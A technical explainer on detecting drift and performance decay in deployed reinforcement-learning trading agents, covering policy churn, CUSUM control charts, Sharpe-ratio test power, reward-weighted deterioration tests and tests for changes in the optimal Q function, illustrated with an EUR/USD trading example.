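Anyone monitoring a policy needs to know how much it changes when nothing is wrong. *Policy churn* is the rapid change in an agent's preferred actions from one update to the next, much of which may serve no purpose. In 2022, Schaul and colleagues found that the preferred action changed in about 10 percent of states per update. More than 50 practitioners estimated how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000.

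Schaul and colleagues found that churn remained high when they held the distribution of training data fixed, and also when they replaced the moving learning targets with the returns obtained. A policy can therefore keep changing even in a stable environment. They attribute churn to the combination of noisy updates and neural networks in which a change to any parameter can affect the output in every state.

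Tang and Berseth express this second part mathematically. For a small update on one state and action $(s,a)$, the change in the estimated value of another pair $(\bar{s},\bar{a})$ is approximately

$$\Delta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a}) \approx \alpha\,\delta\;\nabla_\theta Q(\bar{s},\bar{a})^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size, $\delta$ the error that the update is correcting and $\theta$ the network's parameters. The product of the two gradients measures how far the same parameters affect both estimates. If it is 30 percent as large as the corresponding product for the trained pair with itself, a correction that raises the value of buying on a calm day by 10 dollars also raises it by about 3 dollars on a stressed day.

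Tang and Berseth also found churn in PPO and in two actor-critic methods, TD3 and SAC, on simulated robot tasks. They reduced it by penalising changes between successive versions on a separate batch of data. In one task, a four-legged walker with an enlarged network, the penalty raised the average final score from 3,014 to 4,917. The penalty reduced churn without eliminating it, so their agents could still explore, unlike the Atari agents whose performance collapsed without churn or random moves.

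Churn depends heavily on the design of the system. In the image classifiers of *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026), an update on stored older examples changed 4.39 percent of current predictions, but only 0.33 percent when a mask shielded those predictions from the update. Engineers therefore cannot apply a noise level measured on Atari agents to a currency trader. If their own agent churns as much as the Atari agents, two copies saved one update apart may disagree on a tenth of the reference states, and a difference of that size from last month's version is little evidence of drift.

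Firms that train each new version from scratch need a different baseline. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trains ten classifiers on different samples of the same data and averages the disagreement over all 45 pairs. A market has only one history, so a trading firm would have to use different random seeds or resampled blocks of days instead. If ten equivalent models disagree on an average of 8 percent of reference states, training variation alone can explain an 8 percent difference between this month's model and last month's.

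### Accumulating evidence with CUSUM

Once the normal level of change is known, a monitor can look for small departures that persist. The *CUSUM*, or cumulative sum, is a running total of deviations that restarts at zero whenever it would become negative:

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + y_t - k), \qquad y_t = \frac{x_t - m}{s}$$

Here $x_t$ is the latest reading, and $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of readings in normal operation. Subtracting the allowance $k$ each time keeps ordinary noise from building up. The monitor raises an alarm when $C_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. According to *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of university lecture slides, the best $k$ is half the shift one wants to detect, so $k = 0.5$ suits a shift of one standard deviation.

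Suppose a firm retrains its EUR/USD agent weekly and records how much each new version changes the average position in calm reference states. Normally the changes average zero, with a standard deviation of 500 dollars. From week 5 onwards, something in the training process pushes the position upwards. With $k = 0.5$ and $h = 5$, the sum develops as follows:

| Week | Change in position ($) | $y_t$ | $C_t$ |
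|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +200 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | −400 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 3 | +500 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | +100 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 5 | +800 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 6 | +600 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| 7 | +900 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| 8 | +400 | 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 9 | +800 | 1.6 | 4.7 |
| 10 | +700 | 1.4 | 5.6 |

The alarm comes in week 10, five weeks after the first affected reading. A Shewhart chart, which tests each reading separately and usually raises an alarm at three standard deviations, would not have raised one because no weekly change reached 1,500 dollars. The last week in which the sum was zero provides an estimate of when the change began. Here the estimate is week 3, which is two weeks too early. A second sum, with the sign of $y_t$ reversed, detects falls.

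The *false alarm rate* is how often a monitor raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and the *detection delay* is the time between a change and the alarm it causes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives figures for a two-sided CUSUM with these settings. The CUSUM raises a false alarm once in 465 readings on average, which is about nine years of weekly readings or less than two years of daily ones. The Shewhart chart raises one in 370. After a shift of half a standard deviation, the CUSUM takes 38 readings on average to raise an alarm and the Shewhart chart takes 155. After a shift of one standard deviation, they take 10 and 44. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster only for large shifts, taking 2.0 readings against 2.6 at three standard deviations, so many operators run both.

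A lower threshold detects changes sooner but causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the mean of a noisy series rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at reading 500. A threshold of 2, on the paper's slightly different scale, detects the rise 60 readings later. A threshold of 1 would have detected it much sooner, but it sets off a false alarm at reading 112.

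For rare false alarms, their survey gives the approximate delay as

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{|\ln \alpha|}{D_{KL}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false alarm rate. The KL divergence here is between the distributions of readings after and before the change, not between two policies. For normally distributed readings it is half the square of the shift in standard deviations. A shift of one standard deviation and a rate of 1 in 465 give a delay of about 12 readings, close to the textbook's 10. By this formula, making false alarms ten times rarer costs only about five more readings, while a shift half as large takes four times as long to detect.

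These figures assume independent readings. Distances from the reference policy are far from independent because each version inherits the changes of the one before, so the example uses the change from week to week. Even these changes may be dependent if successive training sets overlap, and the firm should then set its threshold by simulation. It also has to account for the number of charts it runs, because ten independent charts, each with one false alarm in 465 readings, would together produce one about every 46 readings per chart.

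*Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) describes detecting gradual shifts as the method's main use. A common alternative, comparing the average of one fixed-length window with that of the window before it, detects such shifts poorly. If the agent's position rises by 100 dollars a week, the average of the last four weeks is always 400 dollars above the average of the previous four. The difference is still 400 dollars in week 100, when the position has moved by 10,000 dollars. Xie and colleagues describe a window test that avoids this problem by comparing recent readings with stored data from before any change. A CUSUM has the same weakness if the operator keeps recalculating $m$ from recent weeks.

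CUSUM can also be slow to detect very gradual drift. In the example, a rise of 100 dollars a week is only 0.2 standard deviations, less than the allowance of 0.5, so the sum will keep falling back to zero. A fixed limit on the distance from the reference policy covers this case because it applies however slowly the policy moves.

### Turnover, holding time and reversals

Reference states show what an agent would do at single moments, but owners also care about patterns over time. *Turnover* is the total size of the agent's position changes, *holding time* is how long it stays on one side of the market, and a *reversal* is a switch from long to short or back. If the EUR/USD trader starts with nothing and holds 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on five successive days, its turnover is 0.5 + 1 + 1 = 2.5 full positions. It reverses twice, each time after two days on one side, and pays 2.50 dollars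 in fees.

In live trading, these figures depend on the market as well as the policy. As long as the small-trader assumption holds, an operator can isolate the policy's effect by replaying the same stored price history through the old and new versions. The replay also reveals differences that build up over several days, which comparing the versions on isolated states would miss.

*Dynamical Priors as a Training Objective in Reinforcement Learning* (Subaharan, 2026) uses similar measures in tests with simple artificial signals, where agents must decide when to act. It records the probability of acting at each of 100 steps, counts how often this probability crosses 0.5, notes when it first exceeds 0.6, and takes the largest change between two steps as a measure of abruptness. One agent learned only from rewards, while the other was also trained to make its probabilities follow a gradual build-up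 of evidence.

When the signal began to rise slowly after a noisy period, the second agent crossed 0.5 an average of 1.63 times per run, compared with 5.35 for the first. The variance in its timing was also lower (12.4 against 16.8). But its largest single change was about twice as big, so which agent was steadier depended on the measure.

In another test, where the signal hovered around a threshold, the agent trained only on rewards had no crossings and no variance in timing because it never committed to acting. A trading agent that has stopped trading would also have no reversals and very low turnover, so these indicators need a minimum as well as a maximum.

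Another indicator compares the overall mix of actions with the expected mix. *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) does this for robots, pooling all the actions in a task and measuring their distance from a human expert's actions. This method needs no access to the policy, but it can miss opposite changes in different situations because they cancel out.

The mix of actions can still give an early warning. *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory* (2026), a study of AI in regulated finance, simulated agents with eight types of action, one of them prohibited. A monitor that compared the mix of actions with the expected mix gave a median warning of 65 steps before a violation, compared with 12 for a monitor that counted only prohibited actions. Both were limited to false alarms in at most 5 percent of normal runs. The simulation favoured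 the first monitor because the agents always shifted among permitted actions before turning to the prohibited one. An agent that went straight to the prohibited action would give no such warning.

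## Detecting falling performance in noisy returns

Most owners watch profit first. They can measure it without access to the policy or stored test cases, and it also reflects staleness, which comparing policy versions on reference states cannot reveal. But trading profits are so noisy that a serious fall in performance can take years to detect.

Suppose the EUR/USD trader earns 8,000 dollars in an average year, with a standard deviation of 8,000 dollars. If the risk-free rate is zero, its annual Sharpe ratio is 1. Over 250 trading days, it averages 32 dollars a day, with a daily standard deviation of about 506 dollars. If profits are normally distributed, the agent will lose money in about one year in six even when it works as intended. If its expected profit falls to zero, it will still make money in half of all years.

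### How long a fall takes to show

A Sharpe ratio calculated from past returns is only an estimate. For $n$ independent, normally distributed returns, Benhamou (2018), in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*, gives its standard error as approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+SR^2/2}{n}}$$

where $SR$ is the ratio per period. An annual ratio of 1 corresponds to a daily ratio of $1/\sqrt{250}$, or 0.063, so with daily returns the $SR^2$ term is negligible. In annual terms, the standard error after $T$ years is then about $1/\sqrt{T}$.

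Assume that the owner knows the agent's normal annual ratio, $S_0$, and tests whether it has fallen. The owner collects $T$ years of returns and raises an alarm if the estimate is below $S_0 - 1.645/\sqrt{T}$. If nothing has changed, this happens 5 percent of the time. If the true ratio has fallen by $\Delta$, the estimates centre on $S_0 - \Delta$. For the test to detect the fall in 80 percent of cases (its *power*), the alarm threshold must lie 0.842 standard errors above that new centre:

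$$S_0 - \frac{1.645}{\sqrt{T}} = S_0 - \Delta + \frac{0.842}{\sqrt{T}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \left(\frac{1.645+0.842}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

A fall of 1.0 therefore takes 6.2 years to detect, and a fall of 0.5 takes about 25. The EUR/USD trader would miss about 50,000 dollars of profit before its owner could expect to notice that its edge had gone. Accepting a 20 percent risk of a false alarm would shorten the 6.2 years to 2.8. In *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd list ignoring statistical power among five common errors in using the ratio.

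This calculation assumes a single test at the end of a fixed period. An owner who doesn't know when a fall might begin needs a running test such as the CUSUM, which Philips, Yashchin and Stein applied to fund managers in 2003. According to their abstract, it can detect in 40 months that a manager is merely matching the benchmark, rather than the often-quoted 40 years. Much of this speed comes from accepting more false alarms. For a fall of 0.5 in the annual ratio, a standard approximation gives a false alarm about every seven years when the average delay is 40 months. Allowing only one false alarm in 20 years raises the average delay to about 80 months.

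Many owners look at drawdowns instead. In *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017) calculated how long and deep a drawdown can be through bad luck alone. At the end of ten years, a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of $SR$ has a 5 percent chance of being in a drawdown longer than about $2.14/SR^2$ years, and the same chance of being in one deeper than $1.5/SR$ times its annual volatility. For the EUR/USD trader, these limits are about two years and 12,000 dollars. A strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 has a 5 percent chance of being in a drawdown that has lasted seven years or more.

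### Uncertain baselines and irregular returns

The formula treats the normal Sharpe ratio as known, but the owner has to estimate it. If the estimate comes from $T_0$ years of earlier returns, its own error adds to that of the live record, and the waiting time becomes

$$T = \frac{1}{(\Delta/2.487)^2 - 1/T_0}$$

With ten years of earlier returns, a fall of 1.0 takes 16 years to detect. With only six, the test cannot reach 80 percent power, however long the agent trades. The table compares this with the effect of correlation between successive daily returns.

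| Fall in annual Sharpe ratio | Known baseline, independent returns | Known baseline, daily correlation of 0.2 | Baseline from ten years of returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 years | 37 years | never |
| 1.0 | 6.2 years | 9.3 years | 16 years |
| 2.0 | 1.5 years | 2.3 years | 1.8 years |

Backtests usually make the baseline too high. If a firm trains 100 versions of an agent with no edge and tests them on the same five years of prices, the best will show a Sharpe ratio of about 1.1 by luck, assuming the results are independent. Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, propose a correction for this selection effect and for returns that are not normally distributed. The problem arises easily in reinforcement learning because every random seed and reward setting produces another candidate.

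An inflated baseline leads to false alarms. If the backtest ratio was 2 but the true ratio was 1 from the start, the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a "fall" of 1.0 after 6.2 years. The owner may then look for a change in the market when the error was in the original estimate. Halving every backtest ratio is a common remedy, but *Backtesting* (2015) calls it a serious mistake because very high ratios need only a moderate reduction, while marginal ones need a much larger one.

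*Why and how systematic strategies decay* (Falck, Rej and Thesmar, 2021) examined published stock-trading strategies and found that the drop in Sharpe ratio outside the original sample was five percentage points larger for each later year of publication. Publication year alone explained 30 percent of the variation between strategies. This effect is consistent with both other investors copying the strategies and researchers overfitting them. Measures of overfitting explained a further 15 percent of the variation, while measures of copying added little.

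A single baseline may also be the wrong standard. An agent with a ratio of 1.5 in turbulent markets and 0.5 in calm ones will appear to deteriorate whenever the market stays calm for long. *Measuring Strategy-Decay Risk* (2026) proposes reporting the lowest ratio across past regimes. This is a useful warning of how bad results can get, but the lowest of several noisy estimates is biased downwards.

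Positive correlation between daily returns makes good and bad days come in runs, so each day adds less information. In a simple process where each day's return has a correlation of $\phi$ with the previous day's, the waiting time is multiplied by $(1+\phi)/(1-\phi)$, which is 1.5 for a correlation of 0.2. Benhamou's tables show that, at that correlation, annualising a daily Sharpe ratio in the usual way overstates it by 22 percent. Negative correlation shortens the wait.

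Fat tails, meaning more frequent extreme returns than a normal distribution would produce, affect drawdown limits more than they affect tests that average returns over years. Landolfi (2026), in *Drawdown Risk Beyond Brownian Motion*, simulated strategies with the same Sharpe ratio and volatility but different patterns of returns. Over three years, the 90th-percentile drawdown was 1.88 times annual volatility with normal returns and 2.48 times for a strategy that usually makes small gains but occasionally suffers a large loss. Until such a loss occurs, an agent's record will make it look better than it is.

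Landolfi found that uncertainty about the true Sharpe ratio had an even greater effect on the largest loss below starting capital, raising the one-in-ten loss by 48 percent. These simulations use a deliberately cautious standard error of 0.71 for a ratio of 1 measured over three years. The formula for daily returns gives 0.58, so the effect may be smaller in practice.

Volatility clustering, the tendency of turbulent days to follow one another, further complicates the error calculation. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) derives a standard error that allows for it. The paper also shows that the usual formula requires volatility estimates to converge at the standard statistical rate, which very heavy tails can prevent.

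### More frequent returns and more bets

Switching from daily to hourly returns does not shorten the time needed to detect a fall in performance. The Sharpe ratio per period shrinks with the square root of the number of periods in a year, but the precision of its estimate grows by the same factor. A fall of 1.0 in the annual ratio is a fall of 0.063 in the daily ratio. Detecting that takes about 1,550 daily returns, which is again 6.2 years. More frequent data improve the estimate of volatility, but the uncertainty about average profit depends on how long the agent has traded.

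Making more independent bets in the same year shortens the time needed to detect a lost edge. If an agent makes $N$ equally good, independent bets at once, its Sharpe ratio is $\sqrt{N}$ times that of a single bet. With 100 bets that each have a ratio of 0.1, the combined ratio is 1, and a complete loss of edge takes 6.2 years to detect. With 400 such bets, the combined ratio is 2, and detection takes 1.5 years. A market maker with a ratio of 10 could detect the loss of half its edge in about three months.

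The bets have to be almost uncorrelated. If every pair has a correlation of 0.01, those 400 bets are equivalent to only about 80 independent ones, and adding more bets can never raise that number above 100. An agent that trades 400 shares but makes the same bet on technology in half of them gains much less than its trade count suggests.

Sanderink (2026), in *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector*, monitors a model that ranks up to 100 US shares by tracking the correlation between its predicted ranking and the actual one, so each date provides evidence from many shares. This monitor rated a random good day above a random bad one 72 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. A monitor that averaged the model's uncertainty about each share did so about 55 percent of the time.

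Sanderink also proves that monitors of the second kind cannot beat chance if the link between inputs and outcomes changes while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Detecting such a change therefore requires waiting for some outcomes. Even with the better monitor, stopping trades on its signal cut the simulated Sharpe ratio from 2.73 to 1.88 and reduced the worst drawdown in a crisis only from 7.4 to 6.7 percent.

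### Weighting rewards by their noise

Some parts of a reinforcement-learning agent's reward sequence may be much less noisy than others. Greenberg and Mannor (2021), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, use this difference to detect falls in performance sooner. Their test is for a frozen policy that runs in episodes, such as repeated attempts to balance a pole. It needs only the rewards, not a model of the environment or access to the policy.

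The test treats the $T$ rewards in an episode as one vector, $X$. From a set of reference episodes, the operator estimates the average reward at each step and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how noisy each step is and how the steps vary together. The test then computes

$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}X$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones, and raises an alarm if $s$ is too low. If the steps are independent, this simply divides each reward by its variance before adding them up. With correlated steps, the weights also allow for information that the steps share.

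An episode might have two independent steps whose rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 10. If both average rewards fall by 1, the plain total falls by 2, but its standard deviation is about 10, so the fall is only 0.2 standard deviations. The weighted sum, which gives the first reward a weight of 1 and the second a weight of 0.01, falls by 1.01, or about one standard deviation. Detecting the change equally well with the plain total would take about 25 times as many episodes.

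Greenberg and Mannor prove that no test with the same false alarm rate is more powerful than the weighted test if the rewards have a multivariate normal distribution, the mean reward falls by the same amount at every step, and the covariance does not change. This holds for a fall of any size. Without normality, the weighted test is still at least as powerful as the plain average for a uniform fall, if it covers enough episodes. Both results assume that the means and covariance are known. In practice, 300 reference episodes gave reasonable results in one of the three test environments.

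A partial version covers falls that affect only some steps. It subtracts the usual averages from the rewards, multiplies the result by $\Sigma^{-1}$, and adds up only the lowest entries. The operator chooses the share of entries to include, which was 90 percent in the experiments. When rewards are normally distributed, this version is close to optimal for small falls.

The alarm threshold needs care because the monitor tests the rewards many times, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. Greenberg and Mannor set it with a bootstrap, a method that simulates new data by resampling old data:

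1. Draw whole episodes at random from the reference set and join them into an artificial history in which nothing has changed.
2. Run every planned test on it at every planned time, and record the smallest p-value. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this bad if nothing has changed.)
3. Repeat this many times, and set the threshold so that only 5 percent of the artificial histories would cause an alarm.

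Resampling whole episodes preserves the correlations within them. The threshold also accounts for running several tests at once and for testing before an episode ends.

Greenberg and Mannor trained an agent for each of three simulated tasks: keeping a pendulum upright (Pendulum), making a two-dimensional cheetah run (HalfCheetah) and making a human figure walk (Humanoid). They froze each agent and recorded between 3,000 and 10,000 reference episodes with it. They then changed the environment, for example by raising the penalty for movement or altering gravity, and ran each scenario 100 times. Each run lasted 30 or 50 episodes, with a false alarm rate of 5 percent per run. The comparison included the plain average, a CUSUM and Hotelling's test, which tests for any change in a vector of averages.

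False alarms stayed close to 5 percent. The new tests detected every increase in movement cost in all three tasks, usually within a few episodes, while the standard tests mostly failed to detect them. In Pendulum, the plain average did not detect the deterioration even when the cost tripled. Reward variance there differed between steps by up to five orders of magnitude, so a few very noisy steps dominated the average. In HalfCheetah, the standard tests sometimes did better with the first 100 steps than with ten full episodes of 1,000 steps, because the later steps added more noise than information.

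The weighting fails when the quiet steps improve slightly while the noisy ones get much worse. In the two-step example, if the quiet reward rises by 0.1 and the noisy one falls by 5, the total falls by 4.9 but the weighted sum rises by 0.05. Something similar happened when Greenberg and Mannor lengthened the pendulum's pole, and the partial version could not correct for it. Shortening the pole triggered alarms even though the average reward had risen.

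Their solution is a mixed test that runs the plain average, Hotelling's test and the partial test together, with a bootstrap threshold for the combination. It never did much worse than the best of the three in any scenario. It is the safest of the tests they compared for an owner who doesn't know what form a fall will take.

### From identical episodes to trading days

A trading day naturally corresponds to an episode, but the weighting helps only if the agent receives several rewards within the day. The EUR/USD trader receives one reward a day, so its weighted test would be the same as a test of the plain average. An agent that trades throughout the day could benefit. For example, if its day has seven periods with independent profits, and profits in the first and last are three times as volatile as in the others, weighting reduces the number of days needed to detect an equal fall in average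 profit across all periods by a factor of about 2.4.

If profit falls only in the two volatile periods, the same weights increase the required number of days about eighteenfold. This is plausible, since an agent may take most of its risk when the market opens and closes. Anyone using the method on a trading agent should therefore also run the plain average, as the mixed test does.

The bigger problem is that Greenberg and Mannor assume episodes are independent and have the same distribution. In markets, turbulent days cluster and volatility changes from month to month. If volatility doubles while average profit stays the same, a single test with a threshold set for a 5 percent false alarm rate will have a rate of about 21 percent. Building artificial histories from independently drawn days also breaks up runs of bad days, so those histories will look calmer than a real market.

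An operator can reduce these problems by dividing profits by a recent estimate of volatility and resampling blocks of several weeks. But the longer the blocks, the fewer there are to resample. Ten years of data contain only 40 separate quarters and perhaps one or two crises. By contrast, Pendulum has 3,000 reference episodes, about as many as there are trading days in 12 years, and all of them come from the same conditions.

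### Tests for continuous monitoring

Later work produced tests that stay valid however often the operator checks the results. Qu, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Propose, Don't Judge*, use one to decide when to retire investment factors, which are rules that rank shares by some characteristic and bet on the ranking. Like Sanderink, they measure the daily correlation between predicted and actual rankings. Their main experiment uses the CSI 500, an index of Chinese shares.

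The method works like a series of bets against the factor. Each day, the detector starts a new bet with one unit of capital, which tends to grow if the factor's edge has fallen below a fixed minimum. While the edge stays above that minimum, no bet has an expected value above one unit, so the total expected capital after $t$ days is at most $t$. The detector retires the factor when the total reaches 1,260, which guarantees an average of at least 1,260 trading days, or five years, before a false retirement.

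Starting a new bet every day keeps a long healthy period from hiding a later fall in performance. With a single running bet, a good record can delay detection because later losses must first offset it. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) derives a worst-case detection delay for its own betting test, and this delay grows with the time before the change.

In simulations of decaying factors, Qu and colleagues' detector had a median delay of 204 to 322 trading days, about the same as a carefully calibrated CUSUM. This is much shorter than the six years for the EUR/USD trader because each daily reading covers about 500 stocks. An average daily correlation of 0.03 with a standard deviation of 0.12 is equivalent to an annual Sharpe ratio of about 4, before trading costs.

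The guaranteed average of five years still allows some false alarms to come early, and the corresponding upper limit on the probability of a false retirement reaches 100 percent after five years. In simulations of healthy factors over ten years, the detector wrongly retired at most 1.5 percent of them when the daily correlation of readings was 0.2 or less, but 8.5 percent when it was 0.4. *Online Detection of Changes in Moment-Based Projections* (2023) gives a method that limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm, given a large enough training sample, whereas classical control charts will eventually raise one if they run forever.

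All such guarantees depend on a correct description of normal behaviour. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) tested similar betting detectors on models that adapt while they run. The detectors raised alarms in all 405 runs on clean data, even at a threshold meant to keep false alarms at least 100,000 steps apart on average. A continual learner could trigger similar false alarms in a market, because its own updates change the pattern of its returns.

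Change detectors for reinforcement learning are often designed for agents that can relearn after an alarm, which a frozen trading agent cannot do by itself. *DARLING* (2026), for instance, makes the agent take test actions at intervals to look for a change, and restarts the learning algorithm when it detects one.

Qu and colleagues come closest to monitoring a deployed trading agent, although their detector evaluates ranking rules rather than a reinforcement-learning policy and does not measure profit. One of their strongest factors by daily correlation predicts that recent price moves will reverse, but the frequent trading it requires costs more than it earns. An owner who adopts a less noisy signal to save time still has to check that it reflects profit after costs.

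## Detecting market changes that alter the best policy

Falling profits can be a sign that something has gone wrong, but they appear late and do not show whether the best policy has changed. Li and colleagues developed a statistical test for changes in the optimal $Q$ function, which determines the best policy. Changes in transitions or rewards can alter this function, but a change in the mix of states cannot. The agent's own behaviour does not affect it either, because the optimal $Q$ describes what the best policy would earn.

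The optimal $Q$ does not change if the EUR/USD trader trades half as often for a month, but it changes immediately if the fee rises from one dollar to five, even when prices behave as before.

A change in $Q$ does not always change the best policy. If the values of buying, staying out and selling in some state move from 30, 0 and −40 dollars to 20, 0 and −30 dollars, buying is still the best action. An alarm from the test is therefore a reason to compare policies, because the old one may still be the best.

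### Testing whether Q has changed

The test uses stored data: $N$ records of $T$ steps each, with the states, actions and rewards. For each candidate date $u$, the analyst estimates the optimal $Q$ once from the data before $u$ and once from the data after it. Li and colleagues use fitted Q-iteration, which starts from a rough guess and repeatedly solves a regression:

$$Q^{(k+1)} = \arg\min_Q \sum \Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^{(k)}(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big]^2$$

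Each round calculates a target for every recorded step from the previous estimate, then fits a new function to these targets. Li and colleagues build the function as a weighted sum of fixed curves, so each fit is an ordinary least-squares regression.

An estimate from only a few steps is very noisy. The test therefore gives less weight to candidate dates near either end of the period and, in the simulations, ignores the first and last tenth altogether. One version of the test statistic is

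$$TS = \max_u \sqrt{\frac{(u-T_0)(T-u)}{(T-T_0)^2}}\;\cdot\;\text{average}\,\big|\hat{Q}_{\text{before } u} - \hat{Q}_{\text{after } u}\big|$$

where $T_0$ is the start of the period and the average covers all recorded pairs of state and action. The weight is 0.5 in the middle of the period and 0.3 a tenth of the way in. If the two estimates differ by 12 dollars on average at the midpoint and by 15 dollars at the earlier date, the weighted differences are 6 and 4.5, so the midpoint supplies the statistic. Two other versions take the largest difference over all states and actions instead of the average, one of them after dividing each difference by its standard error. They suit changes that affect only a few states, which an average would dilute.

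The two estimates will differ somewhat even in an unchanged market, so the analyst needs to know how large a difference chance alone can produce. Li and colleagues find out with a *multiplier bootstrap*. For every recorded step, they calculate the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a') - \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

These errors average about zero when $\hat{Q}$ is right, and the noise in $\hat{Q}$ is approximately a weighted sum of them. To simulate a value that the statistic might have taken if nothing had changed, Li and colleagues multiply each error by a separate random draw from a standard normal distribution and put the results through the same formulas. They repeat this 2,000 times. If 40 of the simulated values exceed the real one, the p-value is 0.02.

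The method searches backwards for the most recent change. It tests a short period that ends today, then slightly longer ones until the p-value falls below 0.05. The longest period that passed is the latest stable stretch, and a new policy is trained on it. If no test fails, the method treats the whole history as stable. Each test has its own 5 percent risk of a false alarm, so the risk over the whole search is higher.

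### Results in simulations and among medical interns

Li and colleagues first tried the test on 25 or 100 simulated subjects, each observed for 100 steps, with a change in rewards or transitions at step 50. The false alarm rate was about 5 percent, as intended. The test's power grew with the number of subjects and the amount of data from before the change, and it detected abrupt changes more easily than gradual ones. In a longer simulation, the effect of the agent's action reversed about every 50 steps. Policies retrained after each detected change did about as well as policies retrained with knowledge of the true change times.

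In another simulation, the dynamics changed at step 25 of 50. The test raised too many false alarms on the period that began exactly at the change, because the first few states were still far from their new long-run pattern. The problem disappeared when the period began five steps later, and the estimated dates clustered around step 30 instead of 25. The test could also date a change too late in a market where volatility takes weeks to settle after a shock.

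The real data came from the 2018 Intern Health Study, in which a phone app sent messages encouraging physical activity to medical interns in the United States. Each week, every intern had a one-in-four chance of receiving them. The state was the intern's recent step counts, sleep and mood, and the reward was the step count. Li and colleagues looked for changes in the first 22 weeks and used the last four to estimate how well the resulting policies would perform.

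| Specialty | Interns | Latest stable stretch | Estimated effect of training on it instead of on all 22 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 141 | 6 weeks | 129 to 168 more steps a day |
| Pediatrics | 211 | 5 weeks | 42 to 112 fewer steps a day |
| Family practice | 125 | 22 weeks | none, since the data are the same |

The gain in emergency medicine is about 2 percent of daily steps. This is an estimate from records of the old messaging scheme, because nobody sent messages under the new policy.

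In pediatrics, the p-values fell and then rose again as the period grew longer. Li and colleagues interpret this as two changes, the second of which roughly restored the original dynamics and made the older data relevant again. Recurring market regimes could produce the same pattern. If a crisis separates two similar calm periods, the estimates before and after a candidate date may resemble each other, which shrinks the statistic. An operator should therefore look at the whole curve of p-values as well as the first one below 0.05.

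### Where price data strain the assumptions

The health study had more than a hundred interns in each group, while a trading agent usually has one market history. Under the theory, a single record can be enough if it is long, but market data are very noisy. The EUR/USD trader's owner needs about six years of returns to detect a complete loss of its edge, and estimating a whole $Q$ function from the same days is even harder. An analyst cannot solve this by treating 100 shares as 100 independent subjects, because shares respond to the same news.

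The proofs also require the effect of past shocks to fade. This holds if each day's value is, say, 0.9 times the previous day's plus noise, but an exchange rate behaves almost like a random walk, in which shocks persist. Returns are a better input because their shocks fade faster. However, the theory also assumes bounded rewards and noise without very heavy tails, and extreme market returns are too common to fit these assumptions.

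A further condition is that one action must be better than all the others by a clear margin in every state. A trader will almost inevitably violate it. If buying is best at 1.05 dollars to the euro and selling is best at 1.15, and the value of each action changes smoothly in between, then the best action must tie with another at some rate between the two. Li and colleagues adopted this condition to simplify the analysis and suggest that a weaker one could replace it.

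Finally, the data must include enough examples of each action. Randomizing the messages ensured this in the health study, but if a frozen trading policy always buys in some state, the data will not show what selling there would have earned. A small trader can calculate this from the price history, but a large one cannot do so reliably.

### Comparing behaviour under a fixed policy

Other detectors, such as the edit distances of Lee and Shim, compare the sequences of states that the agent visits under its policy, without estimating values. Suppose C stands for a calm day, R for a day of rising volatility and S for a stressed day. Turning CCRS into CRCS takes two substitutions, so the *Levenshtein distance* is 2. The *Damerau-Levenshtein distance* is 1, because it also counts a swap of neighbouring symbols as one edit.

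Lee and Shim compared ten such measures in a maze of 25 squares, where the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 and otherwise slipped sideways. They kept the policy fixed, generated 1,000 episodes and measured how far each path differed from the best one. They then added random noise to the movement probabilities, generated new episodes and tested whether the average distance had changed. They did this at four noise levels for each of two policies, one deterministic and one with random choices. Three measures detected all eight changes, and the weakest detected five. None of the ten raised a false alarm when the maze stayed the same.

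The Levenshtein distance can reveal that the dynamics have changed, but a larger distance does not mean a larger change or a greater need for a new policy. Under the deterministic policy, the average distance was 2.65 in the original maze, 2.19 at the second noise level, 3.05 at the third and 2.73 at the fourth.

Lee and Shim's second experiment used CartPole, a simulated pole balanced on a moving cart, and changed gravity or the pole's length in 14 small steps. Two measures detected every change, while the plain Levenshtein distance detected eight. But Lee and Shim trained a new neural network for each setting, so the policy changed along with the environment. Two networks trained under the same gravity might have moved the cart differently. Running one frozen network under two gravity settings would isolate the effect of gravity.

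*A Behavior-Aware Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a detector that uses actions and rewards as well as states. A neural network condenses all three into points in a "behaviour space". The detector then compares the points from each round of training with those from the previous round using the *Wasserstein distance*, the least average distance the points in one set must move to match the other. For example, the distance between the points 1, 2 and 3 on a line and the points 4, 5 and 6 is 3. When two sets don't overlap, the Wasserstein distance is still smaller the closer they are, whereas KL divergence is infinite however close they are.

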